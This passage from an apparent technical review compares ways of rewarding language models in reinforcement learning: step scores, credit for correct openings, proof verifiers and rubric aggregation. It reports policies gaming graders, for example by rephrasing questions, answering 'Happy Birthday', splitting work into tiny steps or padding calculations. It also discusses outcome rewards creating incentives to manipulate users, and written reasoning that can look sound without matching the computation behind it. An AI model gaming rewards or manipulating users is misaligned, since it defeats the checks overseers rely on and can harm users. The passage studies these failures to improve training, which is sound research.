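Rewarding progress instead scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose that chance goes from 0.3 to 0.5 when the solver chooses the formula, to 0.6 on finding 49, to 0.05 after the sign slip and to 0 at the end. The steps then earn +0.2, +0.1, −0.55 and −0.05. The intermediate values cancel in the total, as they do with the potentials discussed earlier, so whole solutions rank exactly as they would by final answer, and a lucky answer keeps its full reward. The benefit is that each step gets its own score, and a harmless extra step earns nothing.

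*Rewarding Progress* (2024) uses a separate model, called the prover, to estimate the chance of success. A very weak prover would fail from almost any step and a very strong one would succeed from almost any, so neither could separate good steps from bad. When the experimenters rewarded the chance of success itself, using strong provers, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve a rephrased question as easily as the original, so rephrasing scores well without making any progress.

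### Why DeepSeek set process rewards aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained mainly with outcome rewards. The paper lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
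- Training against a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the grader takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found such models good at ranking finished answers, but judged that they helped too little in training to justify the extra computation. It added that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

Later work supports the third reason. In every run where Cheng and colleagues used step scores alone, the policy eventually exploited them, even with the minimum rule. In one run, this happened at training step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, because the grader's score for each step did not account for the fact that no more steps would follow.

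Their remedy was to check final answers as well, for 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This gave an average of 53.3 on the five tests, compared with 48.3 when the reward depended on final answers alone for all 8,000 problems. But almost all of that 5-point lead came from one test, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5 and 60.0. Combining step scores with final-answer checks also led with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it probably has some real benefit. Cheng and colleagues report that training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

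*VeriGate* uses step scores only where they are most needed, in groups where every rollout fails. It credits each step with its own score plus those of the later steps, then compares these totals across the group. If a group has both right and wrong rollouts, training uses only the final answers.

*VeriGate* also tested the product of step scores as the whole reward. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 31.2%, from 71.1% under final-answer grading. Using the product only when every rollout failed restored accuracy to 71.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy with the product as its whole reward, so the damage depends on the model being trained as well as the grader.

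The gains from *VeriGate*'s method are smaller than its headline figures of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative improvements and are raised considerably by tests on which the models scored very low. Across the six tests, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, reached 26.6% with the smaller model.

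Training with the product taught the model to score well with the step grader used in training, but not with a second one that had played no part in it. The first grader gave the model's solutions an average of 0.51, while the second gave them 0.03. With *VeriGate*, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both models found the right answer less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so better step scores had not yet led to more correct answers.

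These results contradict the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that process reward models are harder to hack than outcome reward models. The guide also uses the theorem on potential-based shaping to argue that process reward models leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem covers only rewards for changes in a potential, and a sum or product of step scores doesn't have that form.

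### Sparing the steps before the first mistake

All-or-nothing grading also has a drawback, because it gives every token of a failed answer the same advantage. If a model chooses the right formula and finds 49 before making the sign error, and another rollout in the group succeeds, training makes the correct steps less likely along with the error.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed answers and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, 34% of the steps came before that mistake. They also had the model continue from these correct openings on 30 competition problems. On eight of the problems, at least one continuation succeeded even though all 32 of the model's original attempts had failed. Some of those successes may simply come from trying more often, since continuing each of the 32 failed answers 32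 times makes 1,024 further attempts per problem.

Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization, works as follows.

1. The policy numbers its steps, and a process reward model scores each one.
2. In a failed answer, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first mistake.
3. Tokens in a correct answer get 1, tokens before the first mistake in a failed answer get 0.5, and all others get 0.
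4. The program averages these values within each answer, then averages the results over the group, and subtracts that from each token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The table applies the method to groups of eight, assuming the sign slip comes halfway through the answer. The all-or-nothing column also leaves out the division.

| Group of eight | Tokens | All-or-nothing | Sound opening rewarded |
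|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 6 sign slips | In a correct answer | +0.75 | +0.56 |
| | Before the slip | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| | From the slip onwards | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| 8 sign slips | Before the slip | 0 | +0.25 |
| | From the slip onwards | 0 | −0.25 |

The second group shows the main advantage of grading the steps over giving the whole answer half marks. When all eight answers are the same near miss, half marks teach the model nothing. If the grader can locate the mistake, training makes the wrong sign less likely and keeps the steps before it, even though none of the eight answers is correct.

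When most answers in a group are correct, the average rises above 0.5, so even sound openings get a negative advantage. With six correct answers and two sign slips, that advantage would be −0.31. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues set such negative values to zero.

The next table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. The methods in the two middle columns also use step scores, but turn them into one reward for the whole answer. The first method mixes the average step score with the final-answer reward. The second gives a failed answer more credit the later its first mistake comes.

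| Starting model | Final answer only (GRPO) | Average step score mixed in | Credit for a late first mistake | Sound opening rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

Partial credit for the whole answer did worse than no partial credit in five of six comparisons, while credit for only the sound opening helped all three models. The gains were modest, at 1.4 to 1.9 points, and may come partly from not dividing by the standard deviation, a step the GRPO runs kept. When the model had 128 attempts at each problem from the AIME, a difficult American math contest, crediting the opening raised the share of problems solved at least once by 2.5 to 6.6 points. Rewarding code by its plain pass rate had the opposite effect over many attempts.

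Liu and colleagues also analyze a simplified tree of H reasoning steps in which few paths lead to the right answer. They prove that the number of samples needed grows at least roughly as fast as 2^H/H under final-answer grading, but at most roughly in proportion to H with their reward. Real solutions don't branch this neatly, but the theorem explains why credit for opening steps should help most with long, difficult problems.

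DeepSeek's first objection, that steps are hard to define, became a practical problem when Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first mistake. The policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps. A large step containing an error then became several small correct steps followed by a wrong one, so more of the answer earned credit. Liu and colleagues greatly reduced the number of steps by withholding the reward from the end of the correct part before the mistake, for as many tokens as the question contains. They call for a more principled solution.

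### A comparison on a very small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) scored steps without a learned grader. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose reference solutions spell out each calculation. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

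| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Process rewards raised final-answer accuracy by 10 points over outcome rewards, a much larger effect than Uesato and colleagues found with a model 140 times the size. The result fits the general pattern that partial credit helps most when full success is rare, although this model started with 33% accuracy when it answered without writing out any reasoning. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the final answer, so process rewards also gave credit for getting it right.

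Palandye and colleagues' results contradict their summary, which states that process rewards also made the reasoning more valid and kept its length closer to the reference. On 45 questions, the reasoning was valid throughout in only 22% of solutions from the model trained on steps alone, 40% from the model trained on final answers, and 60% from the one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The steps-only model's solutions also differed most in length from the reference. The model seems to have learned to produce many calculations, some of them contradictory, with enough matches to earn credit. A sample of 45 is small, but the gap between 22% and 60% is too large to dismiss.

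Matching steps against a reference can also deny credit for a valid method that the reference doesn't use. Someone who factors the quadratic into (2x + 1)(x − 3) solves it correctly without computing the discriminant, 49. A grader looking for the quadratic formula's intermediate results would give that solver no credit for the method.

### When the argument is the answer

A proof has no separate final answer to check, since the problem already states the conclusion. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step and accept or reject the whole proof. A proof in ordinary language needs a grader who can judge the argument.

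Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model judge, which they call a verifier, to score such proofs on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof that clearly justifies every step
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for fatal logical errors or critical gaps

A proof that cites a known result without proving it cannot score 1. Experts scored sample proofs by these definitions, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs. This reward also gives partial credit for near misses, which encourages hedging. If a verifier assigns a 45% chance to a correct score of 1, a 45% chance to 0 and a 10% chance to 0.5, its expected reward is 0.55 for answering 0.5 and 0.50 for answering 0 or 1.

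The verifier could also give the right score but invent errors to justify it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another judge to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the explanations in the self-assessment are sound, the rewards are as follows.

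| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A near miss therefore earns more if the model's self-assessment includes the flaw. In practice the gap would be wider than 0.62 versus 0.50, because a self-assessment that omits a real error would also lose marks for its explanation.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a lot of extra computation to generate, check and revise proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Eleven of its twelve Putnam proofs were complete, and the other got 8 points out of 10 because of minor errors. The verifier would give such a proof only 0.5, so the training scale penalizes small flaws more than the contest does. Shao and colleagues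 didn't report a run without the middle score, so the results don't show how much the 0.5 contributed.

The grading instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describe scores from 0 to 7 but count 6 and 7 as correct and everything lower as incorrect. They describe both 5 and 6 as "largely correct", so the pass mark falls between two scores with the same description.

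### The safety argument for supervising steps

Final answers in mathematics are easy to check, but many other outcomes can look good for bad reasons. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximize users' reported satisfaction, which might influence people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead reward each action on its merits, regardless of users' later satisfaction, training doesn't favor actions for their effect on future ratings. This removes the incentive to manipulate users, though an action could still influence them by accident.

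Supervising steps should also favor reasoning that people can follow. Lightman and colleagues argue that this supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning in ways humans endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes may reach good results through reasoning that nobody would endorse.

The protection that step-level credit offers depends on how people or programs label the steps. If a step's label is how often continuations from it succeed, a step that manipulates the user scores high whenever manipulation works, and the incentive to manipulate returns. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about human graders, who may judge a step by the outcome they expect from it.

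People must also understand a step to judge it. A computer can score a chip layout by its area and power use, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. If a model finds a good method that its graders can't follow, a process reward may discourage the model from using it.

The steps a model writes may not match the computation that produced its answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, and they urge particular caution where a model might deceive. A process reward scores the written steps, so it can teach a model to write steps that look sound without changing how it reaches its answers.

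## How should the points of a rubric be combined into one reward?

Many useful answers, such as medical advice, have no final result to check and no fixed series of steps, but a grader can still judge them against a rubric with criteria such as "recommends a safe dose". GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so a developer has to combine the verdicts on those criteria into one reward, usually by adding up points.

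### Adding up the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, and a model judge can answer each with yes or no. Every criterion has a label, which sets its weight:

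- Essential (1.0): a fact or safety check without which the answer is invalid.
- Important (0.7): reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality.
- Optional (0.3): helpful style or extra depth.
- Pitfall (0.9): a common mistake, which earns the points if the answer avoids it.

The reward is the share of the available weight that an answer earns:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

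With only one criterion, this is ordinary all-or-nothing grading.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, including the labels, and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This is like a teacher's holistic grade, except that the judge sees the list of criteria. It needs one request per answer, whereas the sum needs one per criterion.

The single rating did best. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, but their evidence against adding up points is weak because they show the gap between the single rating and the weighted sum only in a chart, without giving a number.

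The content of the rubrics had a clearer effect. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the model scored 23.9% after training with ratings alone, 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without seeing a reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics based on a reference answer. It scored 34.8% with rubrics written by people.

The weights, on the other hand, may not have helped. Another set of runs scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% with the labels removed. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, while dropping the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because models are bad at predicting which mistakes other models will make. The wording may also be to blame. One of their sample pitfalls begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that answers yes has found a mistake, but the formula counts a yes as a success.

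In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) let the judge award part of a criterion's points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions drawn from scientific and technical documents, and showed the source passage to the judge but not to the model. Its average rubric score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A model trained instead to imitate answers from the same documents scored 41.8%.

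The experiment had only one training run, used the same judge for training and testing, and included no comparison with all-or-nothing grading or a single rating. It shows that a model can learn from partial points on many criteria, but not that it learns more than it would from a simpler reward. Accuracy on GPQA's main set also rose, from 25.2% to 33.9%. Those questions have four options, so the starting model did about as well as guessing. Some of the gain may come from learning to give a usable answer.

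Bhattarai and colleagues do offer a good argument for judging criteria separately, which is that the judge's random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This equals the number of criteria when all weights are the same. Errors that the judge repeats across criteria don't cancel.

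### How optional points can make up for a dangerous dose

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (blood that is too acidic) should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

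Suppose one answer works through the formula and tells the doctor to give all 780 mEq in four hours, without any warning. Another says only to give about 150 mEq, because a full correction would be too fast and could harm the patient. The table shows how both score under this question's rubric, using the label weights from training.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Full dose | Short and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
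| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | yes | no |
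| Doesn't leave out the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Points, out of 5.3 | | | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The answer with five times the recommended dose wins, and it wins because of the optional criterion. Without that remark about severity, it would score 0.45. (A strict judge might also fail it on the calculation, because the original criterion mentions the adjusted dose, and it would then score 0.38.)

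Even a gap of 0.02 can do harm, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with four dangerous and four safe answers, the dangerous ones would get an advantage of +1 and the safe ones −1.

Giving the dose more weight would fix this comparison. But under any weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missing point if the rubric offers enough others, and models are good at writing long answers that collect them. The weighted sum is a compensatory rule, the kind Sadler describes for teachers. The two main remedies add conjunctive rules, under which other points cannot make up for some failures.

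### Vetoes and gates

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use a veto in *V-Rubrics*. They trained the model Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about pictures, with half of the reward for the final answer and half for the rubric. If the judge confirms that an answer has fallen into a pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture, the answer gets no reward for either half. A failed request to the judge doesn't trigger the veto.

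Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, put a gate on the essential criteria instead. Their method, RLR³, also trains models on pictures. It labels each criterion as essential or additional and scores it from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum, unless one of these conditions sets it to zero:

- The answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion.
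- It scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.

An answer can therefore keep its points if it narrowly misses one essential criterion, but not if it narrowly misses two. Additional criteria can raise the reward only after the answer has passed the gate.

The next table applies a veto and a gate to the bicarbonate question, using the same points as before and omitting the other parts of each method.

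| Answer | Plain sum | Veto for the pitfall | Gate on essential criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose, no warning | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Full dose, with a warning about overcorrection | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Safe dose, short | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Safe dose, with everything but the optional remark | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The veto stops the first answer but not the second, which mentions the risk and then recommends the dangerous dose anyway. The veto misses it because the rubric's pitfall is the missing warning, not the dose that could harm the patient. The gate stops both answers, but it also gives zero to the short safe answer for omitting the formula, which is also labeled essential. A gate needs labels that separate dangerous answers from incomplete ones, and this rubric uses "essential" for both.

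RLR³ also stretches the scores on each criterion within a group before applying the gate, so that small differences show up in the ranking. If every answer in the group scores above a set threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose two essential criteria each ask the model to copy a line of text from the picture, and the scores on both run from 0.90 to 0.99. If an answer scores 0.98 on both, each score becomes 0.94. The answer then has two partly met criteria, so its reward is zero. It would have passed if 0.98 had been the group's highest score on both criteria.

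The stretching can also let a failure through the gate. If every answer in a group scores below the threshold and the scores differ, the best score rises to 0.5. That counts as partly met, and the gate allows one partly met criterion.

Neither paper shows how much its rule contributes. Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with all-or-nothing grading of final answers on three training sets, and average accuracy over 15 benchmarks was 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points higher with RLR³. But RLR³ also checks many criteria with a program instead of a judge, and hides the picture and the right answer from the model that reads the response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

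Tian and colleagues report an average of 66.3% on four general and academic tests after training on final answers alone, and 67.7% after adding the rubric. The average rose to 68.0% when they also compared answers on each criterion separately and gave credit for each criterion only up to the sentence that meets it. These comparisons test the rubric and the placement of credit, but none tests the effect of removing the veto. The final method and the run on answers alone also used different batch sizes.

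The case for a veto or a gate therefore rests mostly on examples like the bicarbonate one. It is still fairly strong when a mistake could kill someone, because the developer wants to rule out answers with that kind of mistake even if doing so lowers the average score somewhat. Applying the same rule to a missing heading or a clumsy sentence would throw away most of the rubric's signal.

### Separate scores for the parts of a question

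A sum works better for exam questions with several parts, since each part has its own right answer. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, trains a model judge to compare each part with the reference and mark it 0 or 1. If one part has several blanks, the program first averages the marks for those blanks. The reward is the average over the parts, so a model that solves three parts out of four gets 0.75 instead of zero.

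The judge was trained on more than 200,000 examples, and its marks matched human experts' marks 96.83% of the time. It accepts answers that have the same meaning as the reference or are mathematically equivalent to it. This matters because, by the developers' count, a simple program could check only about 63% of the questions in their exam data.

The trained model had the best published results on six of twelve public benchmarks. However, it was first trained on more than 50,000 worked solutions, so these results can't be attributed to the reward alone.

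*StructVRM* judges only final answers. If the second part of a question uses the result of the first, a slip in the first part loses the model both marks, because the judge doesn't give follow-through marks as an examiner might. Averaging the marks can also increase the reward for guessing. To vary the training data, the developers split some multiple-choice questions into separate true-or-false statements. Guessing at four true-or-false statements earns half marks on average, compared with a quarter for guessing at one question with four options.

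A model may also learn the easy parts and neglect the hard ones, as with the paired instructions that Shang and colleagues tested. Averaging gives every part the same weight, whether nearly every answer gets it right or almost none does.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, drop the assigned points. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), treats each criterion as a test question and each answer as a test-taker. It estimates the level of quality that best explains which criteria the answer passed and failed.

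Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, as in the two-parameter model from test theory. Each answer has a quality, z. The chance that the answer meets the criterion is

P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. A round of training works as follows.

1. The judge gives a yes or no for every criterion on every answer in the group.
2. A small network reads the question and the text of each criterion, and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination.
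3. For each answer, the program looks for the best-fitting quality. It multiplies together the probabilities of all the verdicts at a given z, using P for a criterion met and 1 − P for one missed. It then multiplies the result by exp(−z²/2σ²), which favors values near zero, and picks the z with the highest product.
4. GRPO uses that z as the reward.
5. The program adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the new verdicts better.

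Step 3 needs the extra factor because an answer that meets every criterion would otherwise have infinite quality. The network works from text, so it can handle a rubric it has never seen. Step 5 keeps the network's estimates current as the model improves and difficult criteria become easy.

Yazdani and colleagues prove that every pattern of verdicts has exactly one best-fitting quality, and that meeting one more criterion always raises it if nothing else changes. They also prove that two answers with equal points can get different rewards. The table shows this for rubrics with two criteria worth one point each. Every answer in it meets exactly one criterion and would get 0.5 from a sum. (The calculations set σ to 1 and, unless the table gives another value, discrimination to 1.)

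| The two criteria | Meets only the first | Meets only the second |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulties 0 and 2 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Difficulties −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulties −2 and 0 | −0.43 | −0.62 |
| Both of difficulty 0, discriminations 2 and 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

In the first rubric, the second criterion is so hard that an answer of average quality would meet it only 2% of the time. Meeting it is strong evidence of high quality, while missing it barely counts against an answer. The answer that meets only the hard criterion therefore gets a higher reward, 0.62 compared with 0.43.

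RRT gives the most weight to surprising verdicts, whether they are passes or failures. If an answer has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, a pass pulls the estimate up nine times as strongly as a failure pulls it down, and at 90% the ratio is reversed. In the third rubric, the answer that meets the harder criterion therefore gets the lower reward, because it misses one that almost every answer meets. In the second rubric, the two surprises are equally large, so the answers tie.

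Both criteria in the last rubric are of average difficulty, but the first separates good answers from bad ones much more sharply, so the program gives it more weight.

The differences in the first and third rubrics depend on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve that Rasch used, the ranking depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria an answer meets, so difficulty can't break a tie. Yazdani and colleagues compared this curve with the bell curve on pairs of answers that met equally many criteria, with all discriminations set to 1. The bell curve separated 83% of these pairs in their medical data and 39% in one of their science sets, while the logistic curve separated none.

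Yet the two curves fit the data almost equally well. The bell curve gave a criterion that an answer met a higher predicted chance of being met than one it missed 87.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the logistic curve. The way RRT breaks many ties thus depends on which curve is assumed, and the data give little reason to prefer either.

A further theorem concerns how well a reward separates answers that differ slightly in quality. Its measure is

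(slope of the average reward as quality rises)² / (variance of the reward)

If the model is right, no way of scoring the verdicts can beat a score based on their probabilities on this measure, and RRT's reward closely follows that score. Fixed points can match it at one level of quality, but not at every level once the criteria differ. For an answer of average quality, equal points reach 98% of the maximum in the first rubric in the table and 74% in the last. Unequal discrimination is therefore a much stronger reason to use RRT than unequal difficulty.

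### What the model assumes

RRT applies item response theory only to yes-or-no verdicts, so an answer that half meets a criterion still gets a yes or a no. Rubrics like those of RLR³, where a judge can award 0, 0.5 or 1, would need an item response model for ordered scores, such as the partial credit model.

It also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single quality. The full-dose answer to the bicarbonate question shows good arithmetic and bad clinical judgment, but RRT represents both with one number. A rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity would have the same problem, because a more thorough answer is likely to be longer.

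Criteria should also be independent once quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality accounts for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and that most of the rest is between criteria with similar wording. Two near-copies of a criterion would count as two pieces of evidence. Andrich warned about the same illusion with repeated test items.

For a medical rubric, RRT's most serious limitation is that a criterion's value as evidence of quality can differ from its importance. If most of a model's answers recommend the full 780 mEq, RRT will treat the safe dose as a difficult criterion, and missing it will barely lower an answer's reward. A developer who cares about the dose still needs a veto or a gate.

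### Did it work better than a sum?

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four collections of questions with rubrics (Medical, Science, RaR Science and RubricBench), using eight answers per question and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table gives averages over the four collections. POW3R, another method from 2026, keeps the weights people assigned but rescales each one according to how much the verdicts differ between the answers in a group.

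| Reward used in training | Criteria met | Available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| RRT | 75.1% | 75.5% |

RRT scored 1.7 percentage points higher than the weighted sum even in the last column, which measures exactly what training on the weighted sum is meant to raise. RRT's lead was larger on criteria the starting model often missed. In Medical and Science, it was 2.8 to 5.6 points on criteria of medium difficulty or harder.

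RRT had no clear advantage with two other models. It scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yazdani and colleagues also did only one training run for each condition, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. The 1.7-point lead in one model out of three could therefore be partly luck.

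A separate test gives another reason for caution. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts. When the task was to tell which answers met a given criterion, RRT scored 65.8%, the same as averaging the other verdicts. RRT did better, 79.5% to 69.3%, when the test also mixed different criteria, because it accounts for how hard each one is. But GRPO compares answers to the same question under the same rubric, so distinguishing better answers matters more than distinguishing harder criteria. The answers in this test came from the two models that gained nothing from RRT, so the two results are consistent.

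POW3R changes less than RRT. It still adds up points, with one weight per criterion for the whole group, so two answers with the same weighted total tie. Verdicts on a criterion vary most when about half the answers meet it, so a criterion that only one answer in eight meets would normally count for less under POW3R, whereas RRT may treat that one success as strong evidence. POW3R also starts from the weights people assigned, which helps if those weights reflect real danger.

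Both methods address criteria that don't distinguish between the answers in a group. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in the group. In a plain sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every answer's reward, so subtracting the group's average cancels its effect.

### Judging only half the criteria

Judging took longer than any other measured part of training, so skipping criteria that reveal little about the answers' quality could save time. RRT chooses which criteria to judge by their information, the measure of precision from test theory. A criterion is most informative when its difficulty is close to the quality of the answers, so that each answer has about an even chance of meeting it. The program judges the most informative criterion for the group, updates its estimates of the answers' quality, and then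 chooses the next criterion.

With half the criteria judged, the model trained with RRT earned 73.9% of the available points, compared with 75.2% for the same version of RRT with every criterion judged and 73.8% for a weighted sum with every criterion judged. Judging half the criteria therefore lost most of RRT's advantage over the weighted sum, but in Medical and Science it roughly halved the judging time and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%.

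Choosing the criteria carefully explains only part of this result. When the program picked half of them at random, RRT still scored 73.2%, while the weighted sum fell to 71.4%. RRT seems to handle missing verdicts better than the weighted sum does, however the program selects the criteria.

The selection rule can leave out checks for rare but serious faults. If 98% of answers avoid a dangerous dose, the criterion that checks the dose carries less than a fifth as much information as an equally sharp criterion that half the answers meet. A program with a limited budget would tend to use its requests on other criteria, so the developer would have to make the safety check compulsory.

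## What happens when the grader misjudges near misses?

Every reward described so far depends on the grader's verdicts, and a grader can misjudge near misses in two ways. It can give a near miss full marks, or it can give a correct answer too little credit because it looks like a near miss. For the quadratic, a judge might overlook the wrong sign, or might reject "3 and −2/4" because the reference answer has −1/2.

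The table shows how each mistake changes the GRPO advantages in the earlier group of one correct answer, three near misses and four wrong answers. A near miss gets half marks.

| Answer | No mistakes | Near misses get full marks | Correct answer gets zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.98 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Near miss | +0.54 | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

If near misses get full marks, training reinforces each of the three near misses as strongly as the correct answer, so it doesn't teach the model to fix the sign. If the correct answer gets zero, training makes it less likely, along with the wrong answers, and makes the near misses more likely. Giving the correct answer half marks would be only a little better, because it would tie with the near misses at +1.

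Rejecting a correct answer for its unusual form does little harm if the model can also write the answer in the usual form. But if the only method the model can carry out produces the unusual form, training removes the model's only correct answers.

### Do model judges recognize a half-right answer?

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models label students' short answers to science questions. Experts had already labeled each answer as correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. They analyzed the results with a version of the Rasch model in which each grader is a test-taker and each student's answer is a test item. A grader gets an item right if its label matches the expert's.

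Both mistakes in the table become more common on harder items. The graders increasingly gave the "partially correct" label to answers that experts had called correct, contradictory or irrelevant, and they often labeled partially correct answers as correct. If a developer turned these labels into rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, a 0.5 would sometimes reflect only the grader's uncertainty, and training would reward answers for being hard to classify.

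Difficult answers tended to be less similar in meaning to the reference answer and to other students' answers. The correlations were only about 0.2 and covered all answers, not just correct ones, but they are consistent with the worry that graders undervalue correct answers written in an unusual form.

On the hardest fifth of one data set, Gemma-3-12B matched the experts 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.1%. These figures are less bad than they look. Cong and colleagues estimated difficulty from the graders' own errors, so the hardest fifth consists of answers that most graders misjudged. Also, none of the 17 models they tested had more than 14 billion parameters.

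A later study by the same group, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether models and people find the same things hard to judge. It compared 17 open-weight models with eight people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency and relevance. The analysis allows for strict and lenient raters:

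log(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = quality − rater's strictness − criterion's strictness − threshold

A rating task counts as hard if the actual ratings stay far from what this formula predicts. People and models agreed moderately on quality, with a rank correlation of 0.37 overall and 0.69 between the three experts and the seven largest models. They agreed much less on which tasks were hard, with a correlation of only 0.09 in both comparisons. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a small number of raters can give only a rough measure of difficulty.

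The differences between criteria are clearer. For factual consistency, 75% of the tasks were hard for the models by this measure and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A fluent summary with one wrong fact is a near miss that matters, and the models' ratings were least predictable on factual consistency. Cong and colleagues suggest sending human reviewers the cases that are easy for people but hard for models.

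### Are coarse scales more reliable?

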